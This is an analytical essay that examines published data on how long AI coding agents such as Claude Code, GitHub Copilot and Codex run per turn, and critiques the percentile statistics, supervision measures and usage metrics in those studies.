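It found that the longest turns mostly involve the same kinds of work as shorter ones. It sorted pull requests by type and compared the mix across four groups of turn lengths. New features made up 22% to 25% of pull requests in every group, fixes 25% to 27%, and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) 11% to 14%. The longest turns had about 3 percentage points more feature work and 2 points less refactoring.

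A shift between these types of work would therefore barely affect the longest turns. Even if features doubled from 22% to 44% of the work, the 99.9th percentile would rise by only about two minutes. But the labels don't show how big a job is. A "fix" can be one line or a week's work, so people could hand over much larger jobs without changing the mix of labels.

### Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 side by side

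Jellyfish Research charts the 99.9th percentile separately for two Claude models. Opus 4.6 stays at roughly 70 to 100 minutes. Opus 4.7 starts lower, rises above 150 minutes during early adoption and settles near 90 by late April. Jellyfish Research concludes that newer models let agents run for longer.

This is the best published evidence that a more capable model lengthens turns. Both models ran in the same product, at the same companies and during the same weeks, so a holiday or a change that affected all of Claude Code can't easily explain a difference in their turn lengths. Anthropic looked for a jump with a new model in its own chart, which combines all models, and didn't find one.

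But the jump didn't last, and Opus 4.7 ended up at about 90 minutes, within the range where Opus 4.6 had been all along. Any lasting effect Opus 4.7 had on turn length was too small to distinguish from Opus 4.6's ordinary variation.

Jellyfish Research's Opus 4.7 line starts in mid-March, about a month before the release date of 16 April given in Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*. Anthropic mentions early-access testers in its release announcement, and some may have worked at Jellyfish's clients. If so, the first month of the line covers only a few selected testers. The mid-March date could also be a mistake for mid-April, in which case the low start, the spike and the return to 90 minutes all happened within about two weeks.

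Either way, the early part of the line is based on few turns. If the 18 million turns cover about two months, there were around 300,000 a day. On a day when Opus 4.7 handled 1% of them, or about 3,000, its 99.9th percentile depended on the three longest turns. Smoothing the line helps, but one person testing the model heavily could still have moved it a lot.

### Did the new model get the longest jobs?

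Early adopters may have saved their biggest jobs for the new model. Anthropic encouraged this by announcing that users could hand off their "hardest coding work" to Opus 4.7. Users also had a reason to switch quickly, since the release followed weeks of complaints that Opus 4.6 had become worse, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

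Suppose the models are equally capable, the 99.9th percentile across both is 90 minutes, and Opus 4.7 handles 10% of turns. The table shows how many more long jobs Opus 4.7 would have to get for its own 99.9th percentile to reach 150 minutes, under each of the two tail shapes that fit Jellyfish's percentiles.

| Shape of the tail | Long jobs given to Opus 4.7, relative to its share of turns | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 |
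|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 1.85 | 2.6 times | 150 min | 81 min |
| Exponential, mean 29 min | 7.9 times | 150 min | 48 min |

If the tail follows a power law, the choice of jobs could explain the whole spike, and the drop in Opus 4.6's percentile would stay within its usual range. If the tail is exponential, that percentile would have fallen well below 70 minutes, which Jellyfish Research didn't see. An exponential tail fits the data only if Opus 4.7's share of turns was much smaller. At 3%, for example, Opus 4.6's percentile would fall only to about 83 minutes.

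The later decline fits this explanation well. As more people switched, they brought quick questions and small fixes to Opus 4.7, so long jobs became a smaller share of its turns. Jellyfish Research's explanation is that users need time to discover what a new model can do. That could explain the low start and the rise, but not the later fall of about 60 minutes, unless many of the early experiments were jobs people didn't want to repeat.

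The two models also had different default effort levels. Anthropic raised Claude Code's default to a new level, "xhigh", when it released Opus 4.7, while Opus 4.6 had defaulted to medium on some plans since March. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 thinks more at higher effort levels, especially later in long agent tasks. Opus 4.7's turns could therefore be longer even if people gave both models the same jobs.

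The way Opus 4.7 divides text into tokens may also have lengthened turns. It can use up to 35% more tokens than Opus 4.6 for the same text, so if both models generate tokens at the same speed, Opus 4.7 takes up to 35% longer to write the same answer. A 90-minute turn with 36 minutes of generation would grow by up to 13 minutes without the model doing any more work.

Jellyfish has already used a better method to study cost. *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax*, which it published on the same day as the autonomy study, followed about 17,000 Claude Code users who switched from Opus 4.6 to 4.7. After adjusting for the type and amount of each developer's work, it found that switching was associated with a 17% increase in cost. The same comparison for turn length would show whether people's longest turns grew after they switched. Jellyfish could also plot turn length for both models combined as a single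 line, which would stay flat if users had only moved their long jobs from one model to the other.

A later report from Jellyfish gives a rough idea of how fast companies adopt new models. Between June and July 2026, the share of Claude Code users who used Claude Sonnet 5 rose by 16 percentage points, the largest gain of any model. This figure depends on when in the month a model comes out, and it includes people who tried the model only once. Still, it suggests that a new model could take months to have its full effect on a chart that combines all models, like Anthropic's.

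### More output per turn, but not per minute

Longer turns produced more code. The shortest 90% of turns averaged 0.020 commits (saved sets of code changes) and 0.016 merged pull requests. The longest 0.1% averaged 0.404 commits and 0.178 merged pull requests, about 20 and 11 times as many. Jellyfish Research interprets this as "more-than-proportional gains in productivity" among the top 0.1%.

The gains look less than proportional to the length of the turns. Jellyfish Research doesn't give the average length for each group, but we can bound it from the percentiles. The longest 0.1% of turns averaged at least 94 minutes. The shortest 90% averaged no more than 4.1 minutes, because at least half of all turns lasted one minute and the others in this group lasted at most eight.

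| Turns | Commits per hour | Merged pull requests per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest 90% | At least 0.29 | At least 0.23 |
| Longest 0.1% | At most 0.26 | At most 0.11 |

Even under the assumptions most favourable to long turns, short turns produced slightly more commits per hour and about twice as many merged pull requests. The real gap is probably larger, because most short turns last far less than four minutes. However, short turns may be credited with some work done in long ones. For example, if an agent works for an hour and the developer then tells it to commit the result, the commit could count towards a short turn.

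Long turns do better if the developer's attention is scarce. A developer needs about 20 short turns, each with its own prompt, to match the commits of one very long turn. A developer who can do other work while the agent runs may not care that it is slower.

Most of the longest turns produced no commit. They averaged 0.404 commits each, so at most 40% of them can have produced a commit. At most 18% can have led to a merged pull request. The similar mix of tasks across turn lengths therefore describes only a minority of the longest turns. The rest may have been research, failed attempts, waiting or work that someone committed later.

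### How little did people supervise?

Jellyfish Research classifies supervision as low when the human is active at most 30% of the time. By this measure, 83% of the longest turns had low supervision, compared with 9% of the shortest 90% of turns.

Most of this difference follows from how Jellyfish measures turns. Suppose it calculates the human share as the user's typing time divided by the sum of typing time and agent time. If the user types for one minute, that share is 50% for a one-minute turn and about 1% for a 94-minute turn. The user would have to type for more than 40 minutes to push the longer turn above 30%. A long turn will therefore almost always count as lightly supervised, whatever the user was doing.

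Surprisingly, 17% of the longest turns did not have low supervision. Jellyfish defines a turn as ending when the user does something, so a turn should contain no user activity. Jellyfish Research says it combines turns into sessions to study supervision, so the measure may include what the user did before or after the long turn. If so, some of the 17% were probably uninterrupted runs in sessions where the user was otherwise active.

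The measure also misses supervision without typing. A developer who watches the agent for 94 minutes, ready to stop it, looks the same in the data as one who has left. Jellyfish's later summary, that 83% of the longest runs "involved little human contact start to finish", is fair if contact means typing, but it doesn't show that nobody was watching.

Long turns with low supervision added an average of about 11,800 net lines of code, compared with about 1,000 for long turns with high supervision. Long turns here are the top 1%, which probably averaged about an hour, so the low-supervision ones added around 200 lines a minute. That is a lot for one agent that also has to read files and run tests, so automatically generated files, subagents or a few very large changes may have raised the average. The difference doesn't show that leaving an agent alone makes it more productive. Jellyfish Research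 cautions that people may step in because a run is going badly or because the task needs less code.

### Zed's dashboard stops at the 90th percentile

Zed's *Agent Metrics* (2026), a public dashboard, could provide another check. Zed makes a code editor that can run agents from many companies, and the dashboard shows how long their turns take, from the user's request to the end of the agent's response. In early November, it covered more than 6.4 million turns by 15 agents. But it shows only the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and it breaks results down by model only for Zed's own agent.

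The 90th percentile is a poor guide to the longest turns. An earlier version of Zed's *Agent Metrics* put it at 438 seconds, or 7.3 minutes, for Anthropic's agent. If turn lengths follow a power law beyond that point, the 99.9th percentile would be 73 minutes with α = 2, but more than five and a half hours with α = 1.2. Zed could easily publish the real figure, since about 6,400 of its turns lie beyond the 99.9th percentile.

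Zed's figures show that turn times can change considerably without a new model. In the launch post for the dashboard, Zed reports that the 90th-percentile turn time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its own agent rose 44% in three weeks of March 2026, from 294 to 425 seconds. The median rose only 15%. Zed couldn't tell whether the cause was overloaded servers, a change in how the model handled long conversations or something else. If a new model had come out during those weeks, someone simply comparing turn times before and after its release could have attributed the whole increase to it.

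## GitHub Copilot's traces: waiting and retries inside long runs

A 40-minute turn can contain hundreds of edits or one test suite that hangs. Telling these apart requires a record of every step. The largest published analysis of such records covers GitHub Copilot's coding agent, a rival to Claude Code that runs inside Microsoft's code editors. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

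Liu and colleagues published the study in August 2026. It covers 13.5 million sessions and 95 million turns from 3.2 million users in the United States during the first week of June. The telemetry records the start, duration and outcome of each model call and tool call, but no prompts or code.

### Three-hour sessions and one-minute turns

| | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
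| Session | 4.2 min | 39.5 min | 177.8 min | 62.6 min |
| Turn | 63 s | 163 s | 392 s | 396 s |

At the median, a session lasts four times as long as a turn, but at the 90th percentile it lasts 27 times as long.

Most of the difference is time the agent spends waiting for the user to reply. In sessions with more than one turn, this idle time took up a median of 80% of the session, compared with 14% for the model and 2% for tools. A session at the 90th percentile with that idle share would contain about 35 minutes of agent work.

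Liu and colleagues give two very different figures for how long users take to reply. One is a median of 25 minutes. The other is a median gap of 2.9 minutes between the last model call of one turn and the first of the next, which should include the user's entire reply time. The shorter figure fits much better with the median session length of 4.2 minutes.

It is also closer to the reply times in the University of Washington traces, which Zhu and colleagues first released. In a newer version, SyFI TraceLab reports a median reply time of 86 seconds and a 90th percentile of about 15 minutes. Gaps of more than an hour account for about 90% of all waiting time, and one developer resumed a session after 31 days.

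### At least two thirds of the time in a tenth of the turns

The published percentiles show roughly how much of all turn time comes from the longest turns. Half of all turns last at most 63.4 seconds, the next quarter at most 163.0 and the next 15% at most 392.1. Together, these turns contribute no more than this to the mean:

0.5 × 63.4 + 0.25 × 163.0 + 0.15 × 392.1 = 131 seconds

The longest tenth of turns must account for two thirds of all turn time, or 265 seconds of the 396-second mean. These turns average at least 44 minutes, although the shortest of them last only six and a half minutes.

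This calculation assumes the figures are lengths of individual turns, which may be wrong. The same table lists 7.9 model calls per turn at the 75th percentile, but a single turn must contain a whole number of calls. It also lists a median of 4.5 calls, while the text gives three. Liu and colleagues seem to have averaged the turns within each session and then taken percentiles across sessions. If so, 63 seconds is the average turn length in a typical session, and the median turn is probably shorter.

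The time would probably be at least as concentrated. A session with one 60-minute turn and nine one-minute turns averages about seven minutes per turn, so the average hides the long turn. Counting each turn separately would put even more of the time in the longest tenth, unless sessions with many turns differ greatly from the rest.

A mean this high requires some very long turns. If turn lengths followed a power law beyond the 90th percentile, α would have to be about 1.15, and the 99.9th percentile would be around six hours, almost four times the figure in Jellyfish's Claude Code data. It seems more likely that a few turns stayed open for many hours with little happening. If one turn in 500 lasted a full day, those turns alone would account for 44% of the mean.

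A rough calculation also suggests a lot of waiting:

| Part of the mean Copilot turn | Time |
|---|---|
| Tools: 8.1 calls at 16.7 s | 136 s |
| Model: 8.0 calls at about 10 s | 80 s |
| Neither | 180 s |
| Total | 396 s |

The figure of ten seconds per model call comes from the Washington traces, because Liu and colleagues give only a median, 5.3 seconds. If Copilot's calls averaged more than ten seconds, less of the time would be unexplained. The unexplained time could include waits for answers to permission prompts and periods when a laptop was asleep, though the study doesn't explain whether it counts either as part of a run.

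### Why commands and builds take most of the tool time

The median tool call in Copilot takes 0.17 seconds, but the mean is 16.7 seconds. Two kinds of call account for nearly all of that difference. The last column below shows each kind's share of calls multiplied by its mean duration.

| Tool | Share of calls | Mean duration | Share of tool time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal commands | 17% | 68 s | 69% |
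| Builds | 5% | 78 s | 23% |
| Everything else | 78% | 1.7 s | 8% |

Reading a file takes a fraction of a second because it only copies text from a disk. A build compiles a whole project, and a terminal command can start anything, including an hour-long test suite or a server that never exits. Agents also rarely run these commands in parallel, since one command may change files that another needs.

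The model usually can't continue until it has the result of a tool call. When a group of tool calls took more than 30 seconds, no model call was running for 95% of that time. But short file reads mostly overlap with the model's own work and add almost no time to the turn.

Even terminal commands take a median of a few seconds at most. But the published percentiles imply that the slowest 1% of tool calls averaged at least 13 minutes and took up at least 46% of all tool time.

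This is why the model can be the main cost in a typical run while tools dominate the longest ones. In the newer Washington data, SyFI TraceLab reports these times per request:

| Time per request | Median | 99th percentile | Share of total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model generating | 18.5 s | 13.3 min | 38% |
| Tools running | 0.3 s | 27.3 min | 61% |

Each percentile comes from a separate ranking, so the request with the most tool time isn't necessarily the one with the most generation.

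During long runs, Copilot's agent also has to summarise its context when the context fills up, and this took a median of 22% of the turn's time. Sessions in which this happened were only 7.8% of the total but accounted for 37% of all model calls.

### One night, timed to the second

*My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) breaks down one night in November 2026, when Claude Code agents built 11 features of Blahunka's iPhone app in 14.6 hours. This is only one case, and testing an app on a simulated phone is unusually slow.

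One Claude Code session acted as manager and started a new agent for each feature, one after another. Each agent wrote a plan, built the feature, tested it and recorded a video as proof. Two other agents then reviewed the code, and the agent that built the feature fixed the problems they found and tested it again.

| Activity | Minutes | Share of the night |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the app's interface | 292 | 33% |
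| Other checks on the simulated phone, including video | 287 | 33% |
| Model thinking and writing | 227 | 26% |
| Waiting for code review | 47 | 5% |
| Unit tests, builds and the manager | 30 | 3% |

Another agent worked out these times from the logs and estimated that about 10% of the total time might be in the wrong category. Most of that uncertainty is about which of the two kinds of simulator work the time belongs to, so it barely affects the model's share.

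Doubling the simulator's speed would have shortened the overnight run by almost five hours, compared with less than two for doubling the model's speed. Blahunka instead gave agents separate simulators so that they could work on two features at once, and made several smaller changes. The next run produced twice as many features.

The instructions also added time. Of the 127 problems the reviewers found, 56 were minor style issues, and each of these led to its own round of reproducing, fixing and rerunning. One "feature" was a bundle of eight small items and took four hours. A developer could describe the whole night as a 14.6-hour run, but each agent stopped for plan approval and again for review, so a log of turns would probably show dozens of shorter runs.

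### What happens in a retry loop

Liu and colleagues publish the timeline of one Copilot turn that kept failing. The agent reads a file, builds the project, checks the errors and runs a command, which fails. It checks the errors again, edits a file, rebuilds and runs another command. The whole turn takes 36 model calls and 35 tool calls.

The model calls in the timeline average 6.7 seconds, so 36 of them take about four minutes. At that pace, a 45-minute turn would need about 400 calls. Retries therefore produce extremely long turns mainly when each attempt includes a slow step. If the agent has to run a three-minute build 12 times, the builds add 36 minutes to the four minutes of model calls.

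Failed commands can be very slow. At the 95th percentile, a failed terminal command takes 48 times as long as a successful one. For example, if the slowest 5% of successful commands take more than ten seconds, the slowest 5% of failed commands take more than eight minutes. One likely reason is that a command that hangs doesn't fail until something stops it, so the product's time limit would determine how long it runs.

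The 9% of turns with repeated failures seem to account for about 40% of all model calls. This estimate comes from multiplying each turn type's share of turns by its median number of calls. The products add up to 8.3 calls per turn, close to the actual average of 8.0, and the failing type contributes 3.3 of the 8.3.

It is harder to say how much the failures lengthened these turns. Liu and colleagues sorted turns into types using the number of model calls as one measure, so this type is long partly because of how it was defined. Long turns also have more chances to fail. About 27% of terminal commands and builds fail, so if failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure rises from 27% in a turn with one command or build to 92% in a turn with eight.

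Some failures are also a normal part of the work, since a failed build or test often gives the agent the error message it needs for the next fix.

### When people step in

SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues' collection of published agent logs, contains the conversations that Copilot's telemetry leaves out. By September 2026, it had almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 prompts. Nine in ten Claude Code turns ended in under a minute and a half, but the mean was 6.3 minutes for requests to write code and 3.5 minutes for requests to explain or test it. A few long turns therefore account for most of the total time here too.

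In 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted, the agent's last tool call was the one that ends planning and starts the work, although that call makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. In many interruptions, then, people are rejecting or changing a plan before the agent has edited anything. These interruptions are a form of oversight, but they don't show that anyone was watching a long run.

The rate of corrections and complaints after a turn, about 46%, is approximate because a small language model labelled the prompts. Its labels for whether a prompt was a correction or complaint matched human labels in 79% of a test sample. Baumann and colleagues don't report whether corrections are more common after long turns, but the logs are public, so other researchers could check.

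SWE-chat probably misses some of the worst runs. The recording tool saves a session's log with the code the developer commits, so a session never enters the data if the developer discards everything the agent produced. A two-hour retry loop that produced no usable code would be missing, so the published 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes could be too low. About 16% of the sessions come from the code of Entire.io, which makes the recording tool.

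In the Washington traces, waiting for developers' approval took at most about a fifth of Codex's tool time. Codex records both how long a command ran and the whole time from the agent's request to the result. According to SyFI TraceLab, the difference was 22% of total tool-call time. Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals cause many of the longest gaps, but the difference also includes starting programs and passing back results.

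SyFI Trace Atlas documents the Washington measurements. Under its rules, a message a developer sends while the agent is working can start a new request, so corrections can split a long run into several shorter ones.

### Who runs the long loops

Liu and colleagues divide Copilot's users into five types by how they used the agent that week. The figures are medians for each type.

| User type | Share of users | Turns in the week | Tool calls per turn |
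|---|---|---|---|
| Readers, who mostly search and read code | 41.7% | 6 | 4.8 |
| Coders, who read, edit and run code | 30.4% | 50 | 6.2 |
| Terminal users, who mostly run commands | 11.0% | 7 | 4.0 |
| Deep-loop users, whose agents run long loops | 9.2% | 6 | 20.0 |
| Chat-only users | 7.6% | 2 | 0 |

Copilot's deep-loop users take only six turns a week, compared with 50 for coders. By contrast, the Claude Code users with the most sessions delegate more, and heavy Codex users run longer tasks. Copilot's figures suggest that some people rarely use an agent but give it a large job when they do. Liu and colleagues say these users delegate large refactors, migrations and debugging, but they had no prompts, so they must have inferred this from the pattern of tool calls.

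The study doesn't give turn lengths by user type, but most of the longest turns could still come from coders. If each type's median is close to its average, coders take 79% of all turns and deep-loop users only 3%. Even if 2% of deep-loop users' turns and only 0.1% of coders' turns lasted more than 45 minutes, coders would produce more of these long turns.

A week also provides little data for classifying someone who takes six turns. One turn with 100 tool calls and five with four each average 20 calls per turn, enough to make an otherwise ordinary user look like a deep-loop user. Some of these people would probably be classified as readers or coders the following week.

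Request times in the Washington traces differ considerably between versions of the dataset. According to SyFI TraceLab, the newer version has 52 users instead of 43, and about 84,500 requests instead of 39,000. Every published percentile of request time fell, including the 99th, which went from 43.9 minutes to 37.1. If the newer version still contains all the old requests, the added ones averaged about 3.2 minutes, compared with 4.3 for the originals.

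Much of the added work probably used newer models, since Opus 4.8 rose from 8% to 46% of Claude steps. Requests may have become shorter because these models finished sooner or because the new users brought smaller jobs. In this data set, runs did not get longer as newer models became more common.

### Fewer and heavier sessions at weekends

Copilot use falls at weekends, but weekend sessions involve more work. Sessions averaged about 22 to 28 model calls on weekdays and 27 to 33 at weekends, an increase of about 20%. The number of calls per turn also rose, and the pattern held at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of sessions, so a few very large sessions can't explain it.

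Liu and colleagues suggest that developers take on more ambitious tasks when nobody interrupts them. They also found that deep-loop users were relatively more active at the weekend, so the mix of users may also play a part, if many people who do small jobs take the weekend off.

A change in the mix of users could explain the whole increase. If the medians in the table are close to averages, sessions by coders and deep-loop users contain about 60 tool calls each, while sessions by the other three types average 13. If coders and deep-loop users worked as usual on Saturday while everyone else started 57% fewer sessions, the average session would contain 20% more tool calls, even though nobody had changed the size of their jobs.

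Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) finds that work-related requests to Claude fall at weekends, though less sharply in the highest-paid occupations. This suggests that both the tasks and the people change, but it doesn't show how much either affects run length. If holidays resemble weekends, a 20% effect would be more than enough to explain the 7% decline in Anthropic's longest turns in January.

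The user types can't settle the question because they are based on the same week's behaviour. A developer who asks small questions from Monday to Friday and runs one huge job on Saturday may count as a deep-loop user for the whole week. This would make a change in what she does look like a difference between kinds of user.

Microsoft could answer the question by comparing the same people's turns on weekdays and weekends, using the anonymous user identifiers it already has. The published week contains only one weekend, so the comparison should cover several months.

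## OpenAI's Codex report: agent-hours per day and users' hardest requests

In June 2026, Johnston and colleagues, all employees or paid contractors of OpenAI, published the company's main study of how people use Codex. It measures extreme use per user rather than per turn, tracking how many hours of agent work a user starts in a day and what share of users make at least one very large request in a month. Both measures rose steeply in the first half of 2026, but neither measures how long a single run lasts. As The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* points out, every number comes from the company that sells the product.

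### What counts as an agent-hour

For each turn, the researchers add up the time the model takes to respond to each request and any gaps of up to 30 minutes between responses, including time when tools are running. They drop longer gaps because the agent is often waiting for the user. They then add up the time for all interactive turns a user started in a day, leaving out batch scripts. Overlapping turns count in full, so two agents working side by side for an hour produce two agent-hours.

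The 30-minute rule keeps forgotten laptops and overnight waits out of the data, but it can give similar runs very different runtimes. Suppose an agent spends 12 hours overnight watching another program, all in one turn, and each check takes a minute. If it checks every 20 minutes, all the gaps count and the run adds 12 agent-hours. Checking every 40 minutes would halve the number of checks but cut the recorded runtime by a factor of 40, to 18 minutes, because none of the gaps would count.

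Short waits for the user also count, and they add up when several agents are running. If five agents wait for an answer throughout their user's 25-minute meeting, the waiting adds just over two agent-hours.

### Seventy-one hours in one day

On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had turns running for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary of the study, gives this second figure less precisely, as over 60 hours across parallel agents.

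Seventy-one hours is about what three agents would produce if they ran around the clock. But a user could reach that total in many other ways:

| What the user runs | Number of turns | Longest turn |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents, each on one job for 24 hours | 3 | 24 h |
| Nine agents for eight hours, on one-hour jobs | 72 | 1 h |
| Nine agents for eight hours, on 20-minute jobs | 216 | 20 min |
| One agent on a job that takes three days | 1 | 71 h |

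The last row is possible because the researchers assign a turn's whole duration to the day it started. Readers therefore can't tell from the daily total whether the longest run lasted 20 minutes or three days.

The 71-hour figure does put a rough lower limit on the average turn. Someone who types a prompt every two minutes for ten hours sends 300 prompts, so her turns must average at least 14 minutes to add up to 71 hours. In Jellyfish's Claude Code data, a 14-minute turn is longer than 95% of turns. The limit would be lower if OpenAI's totals include turns by subagents, since the user doesn't have to prompt those.

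This percentile is also calculated across people, whereas Anthropic's is calculated across turns. If 5,000 employees used Codex that day, only 50 of them were above the 99th percentile, so one team's unusual project could change the figure.

The 99th percentile at OpenAI had risen by nearly 88% since 7 April, when it must have been about 38 hours. Lower percentiles grew even faster. If that includes the median, the typical employee's daily total was below 1.4 hours in early April and rose along with the extreme one, unlike in Claude Code, where the median turn length stayed flat. But a daily total can rise because people start more turns. OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters also switched to Codex in large numbers in April, which would have raised the lower percentiles most.

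Outside OpenAI, the 99th percentile rose by about 25% among organizational users, who have business or enterprise plans, and by about 50% among individual users. New users may have held these figures down. Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June. At a steady rate, their number would have about doubled between 7 April and 11 June.

Suppose the newcomers were all light users and that daily totals twice as large are a quarter as common. The doubling of users would then have lowered the 99th percentile by 29%. For the published growth to occur despite this, the 99th percentile among established users must have risen by about 77% in organizations and 112% among individuals. In this extreme case, heavy users outside OpenAI increased their use about as fast as those inside, where newcomers had less effect on the percentile because almost everyone already had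 Codex.

### How many agents at once

The study also reports the largest number of agents each user had running at the same time during the week before 11 June. It counts agents as running at the same time if turns in different conversations overlap for more than 30 seconds. About 67% of organizational users and 64% of individual users never had two agents running at once, and most of the others peaked at two. At OpenAI, only 10.7% of users never had two running at once, and 28.6% had at least five.

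A weekly peak depends on how often people use the product as well as how they work. If one turn in 100 overlaps with another, 33% of people who start 40 turns a week will have at least one overlap, compared with 89% of people who start 220. Those shares match the figures for outsiders and OpenAI staff, respectively, even though everyone in the example has the same overlap rate. Peaks of five or more are harder to explain this way, since at least five turns have to overlap at once. They suggest that many OpenAI employees deliberately run agents in parallel.

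### A request that would take a person all day

The study's other measure of extreme use covers only individual users, meaning those on free or personal paid plans. The share who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more without AI rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. For requests that would take an hour or more, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

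OpenAI's small model gpt-5-mini makes these estimates, with instructions to count only hands-on work and ignore waiting, approvals, builds and the agent's own running time. So a slow test suite shouldn't make a request look larger.

However, the classifier estimates the amount of work a user requests, whether or not the agent finishes it. Someone who asks for a complete online shop and abandons the first attempt still counts. And since agents usually work faster than people, a task that would take a person eight hours may take an agent only an hour or two.

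To check the classifier, Johnston and colleagues had it estimate how long a person would take to solve each of 1,000 random problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores. They were generally longer than the actual times, which the researchers attribute partly to the speed of competitive programmers.

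These results show that the classifier can usually distinguish easy puzzles from hard ones, but not that it can distinguish a six-hour job from a ten-hour one. Codeforces contests usually last two or three hours, so few if any of the problems would take a skilled person all day. The problems are also self-contained, while the difficulty of a Codex request can depend on a large existing project. In its summary, OpenAI calls the estimates directional rather than exact.

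The data come from a random 0.1% of individual accounts that let OpenAI train models on their conversations. People who work on confidential code are probably less likely to allow this. The sample could also be small. If it included 1,000 active users in May, it might have included only about 200 in December, because Codex was growing quickly. The December figure of 2.1% would then represent about four people. The published figures show a twelvefold increase. With a sample that small, chance couldn't explain the whole rise, but the true increase could be anywhere from about fivefold to more than fortyfold.

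The data for February and March are incomplete, which lowers the share for those months because people have fewer chances to qualify. If a full month gives 26%, half a month with the same habits would give about 14%. This doesn't affect the comparison between December and May, but it makes the month-to-month trend between them unreliable.

### More requests or larger ones?

Because one large request is enough for a user to count, the share can rise without any change in the size of requests. If a fraction *p* of all requests qualify and each user sends *n* requests a month, then:

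Share of users with at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose one request in 1,000 qualifies. If each user sends 20 requests a month, 2% of users will have at least one that qualifies. If each sends 300, 26% will. This almost exactly reproduces the published rise.

Classification errors have the same effect. If gpt-5-mini mistakenly puts one small request in 1,000 above the eight-hour line, 26% of people who send 300 small requests will count as having made one over eight hours.

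The study doesn't report the number of requests per user, so we can't check directly how much of the rise came from people sending more requests. But we can compare the shares at the two thresholds, which should imply the same growth in requests per user if nothing else changed.

| Human time needed | December 2025 | May 2026 | Growth in requests needed to explain the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour or more | 35.4% | 70.2% | 2.8 times |
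| Eight hours or more | 2.1% | 25.6% | 14 times |

Under this formula, growth in requests per user can't be the only cause, because the one-hour and eight-hour thresholds imply very different growth. If requests per user rose 2.8 times and the proportion of one-hour requests stayed the same, the proportion of eight-hour requests must have risen about fivefold.

The formula assumes that all users behave alike, which exaggerates the discrepancy. Some people almost never send hard requests, so the share of users above one hour rises more slowly once most of the others have sent one. If users differed very widely, growth in the number of requests alone could explain both rows. But if those differences follow a gamma distribution, a common statistical model, requests per user would have to grow about 25-fold in five months. That is hard to believe, so the requests probably did get larger, possibly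 because new users brought bigger projects than existing ones.

OpenAI could answer the question by publishing the share of all requests above each threshold each month. The study already includes some such figures for May, which show that the first turn in a conversation is more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. People seem to hand over the main job first and then ask for smaller changes, which suggests that the longest runs often come at the start of a session.

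Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has estimated the size of completed work rather than of requests. It asked language models how long each merged pull request from 41 core contributors to Codex's public code would take an experienced engineer without AI. The estimates totaled more than 24 hours on 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This measure excludes abandoned requests, but several small pull requests in one day can still add up to 24 hours. Epoch AI treats the estimates as only an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would build less or build differently.

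### Why OpenAI's own staff use Codex more

OpenAI's staff and its customers have access to similar models but use them very differently. The table shows figures for the period just before 11 June. Skills are reusable instructions for a particular kind of work.

| | Individual users | Organizational users | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's share of all text generated by Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
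| Codex users who used a skill that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |
| Codex users who ran agents in parallel that week | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |

Differences in occupation don't seem to explain the gap. The average engineer at OpenAI generates 99% of her text with Codex, compared with 26.8% for the average engineer at the customers for which OpenAI has good job-title data.

Johnston and colleagues describe OpenAI as an unusually favourable place for agents. Its staff have no usage limits, extra use costs them little, and they get training and share instructions with one another. The gap is therefore evidence that cost, training and ways of working affect how much people delegate. But it is too large to attribute to cost and training alone. OpenAI's staff also know far more about AI than most people, many do work closely related to the models, and some may get new models before customers do.

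The best evidence on user training comes from inside OpenAI. In January, Codex use in departments such as legal and recruiting was close to zero, although engineers were already generating more than half of their text with it. If these departments also had no usage limits, unlimited access alone wasn't enough to get them using it. Codex produced about 20% of their text in early April and about 75% within a month. The increase coincided with a company-wide effort to get people using Codex, with training sessions and regular feedback. However, the product was also improving for office work, so training may not explain the whole increase. These figures also don't measure how long Codex's runs lasted.

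### Agent use by OpenAI's researchers

By autumn, agent use among OpenAI's researchers was far above the June level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, updates the first *Research acceleration* report from September. Both reports cover the research organisation, which includes managers and people who build research infrastructure. They measure agent runtime in eight-hour agent-workdays.

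| Daily use by researchers | September report | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Average agent runtime | 3.1 agent-workdays (25 h) | 5.7 agent-workdays (46 h) |
| Median value of use at API list prices | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile of that value | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |

The September figures are for mid-August, and the November report's dollar figures are for October. The runtime rose elevenfold to 5.7 agent-workdays, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026).

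OpenAI researchers averaged 46 agent-hours a day in autumn, nearly two thirds of the June figure for the 99th percentile of all the company's employees. However, a few very heavy users can pull up an average, and researchers probably already used Codex more than other staff in June. The newer reports may also count runtime differently.

More than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents. In OpenAI's September report, such peaks include subagents, so one agent that starts three others would produce a peak of four. If the November report counts the same way, its figure isn't comparable with the June figure, which counts overlapping turns in separate conversations.

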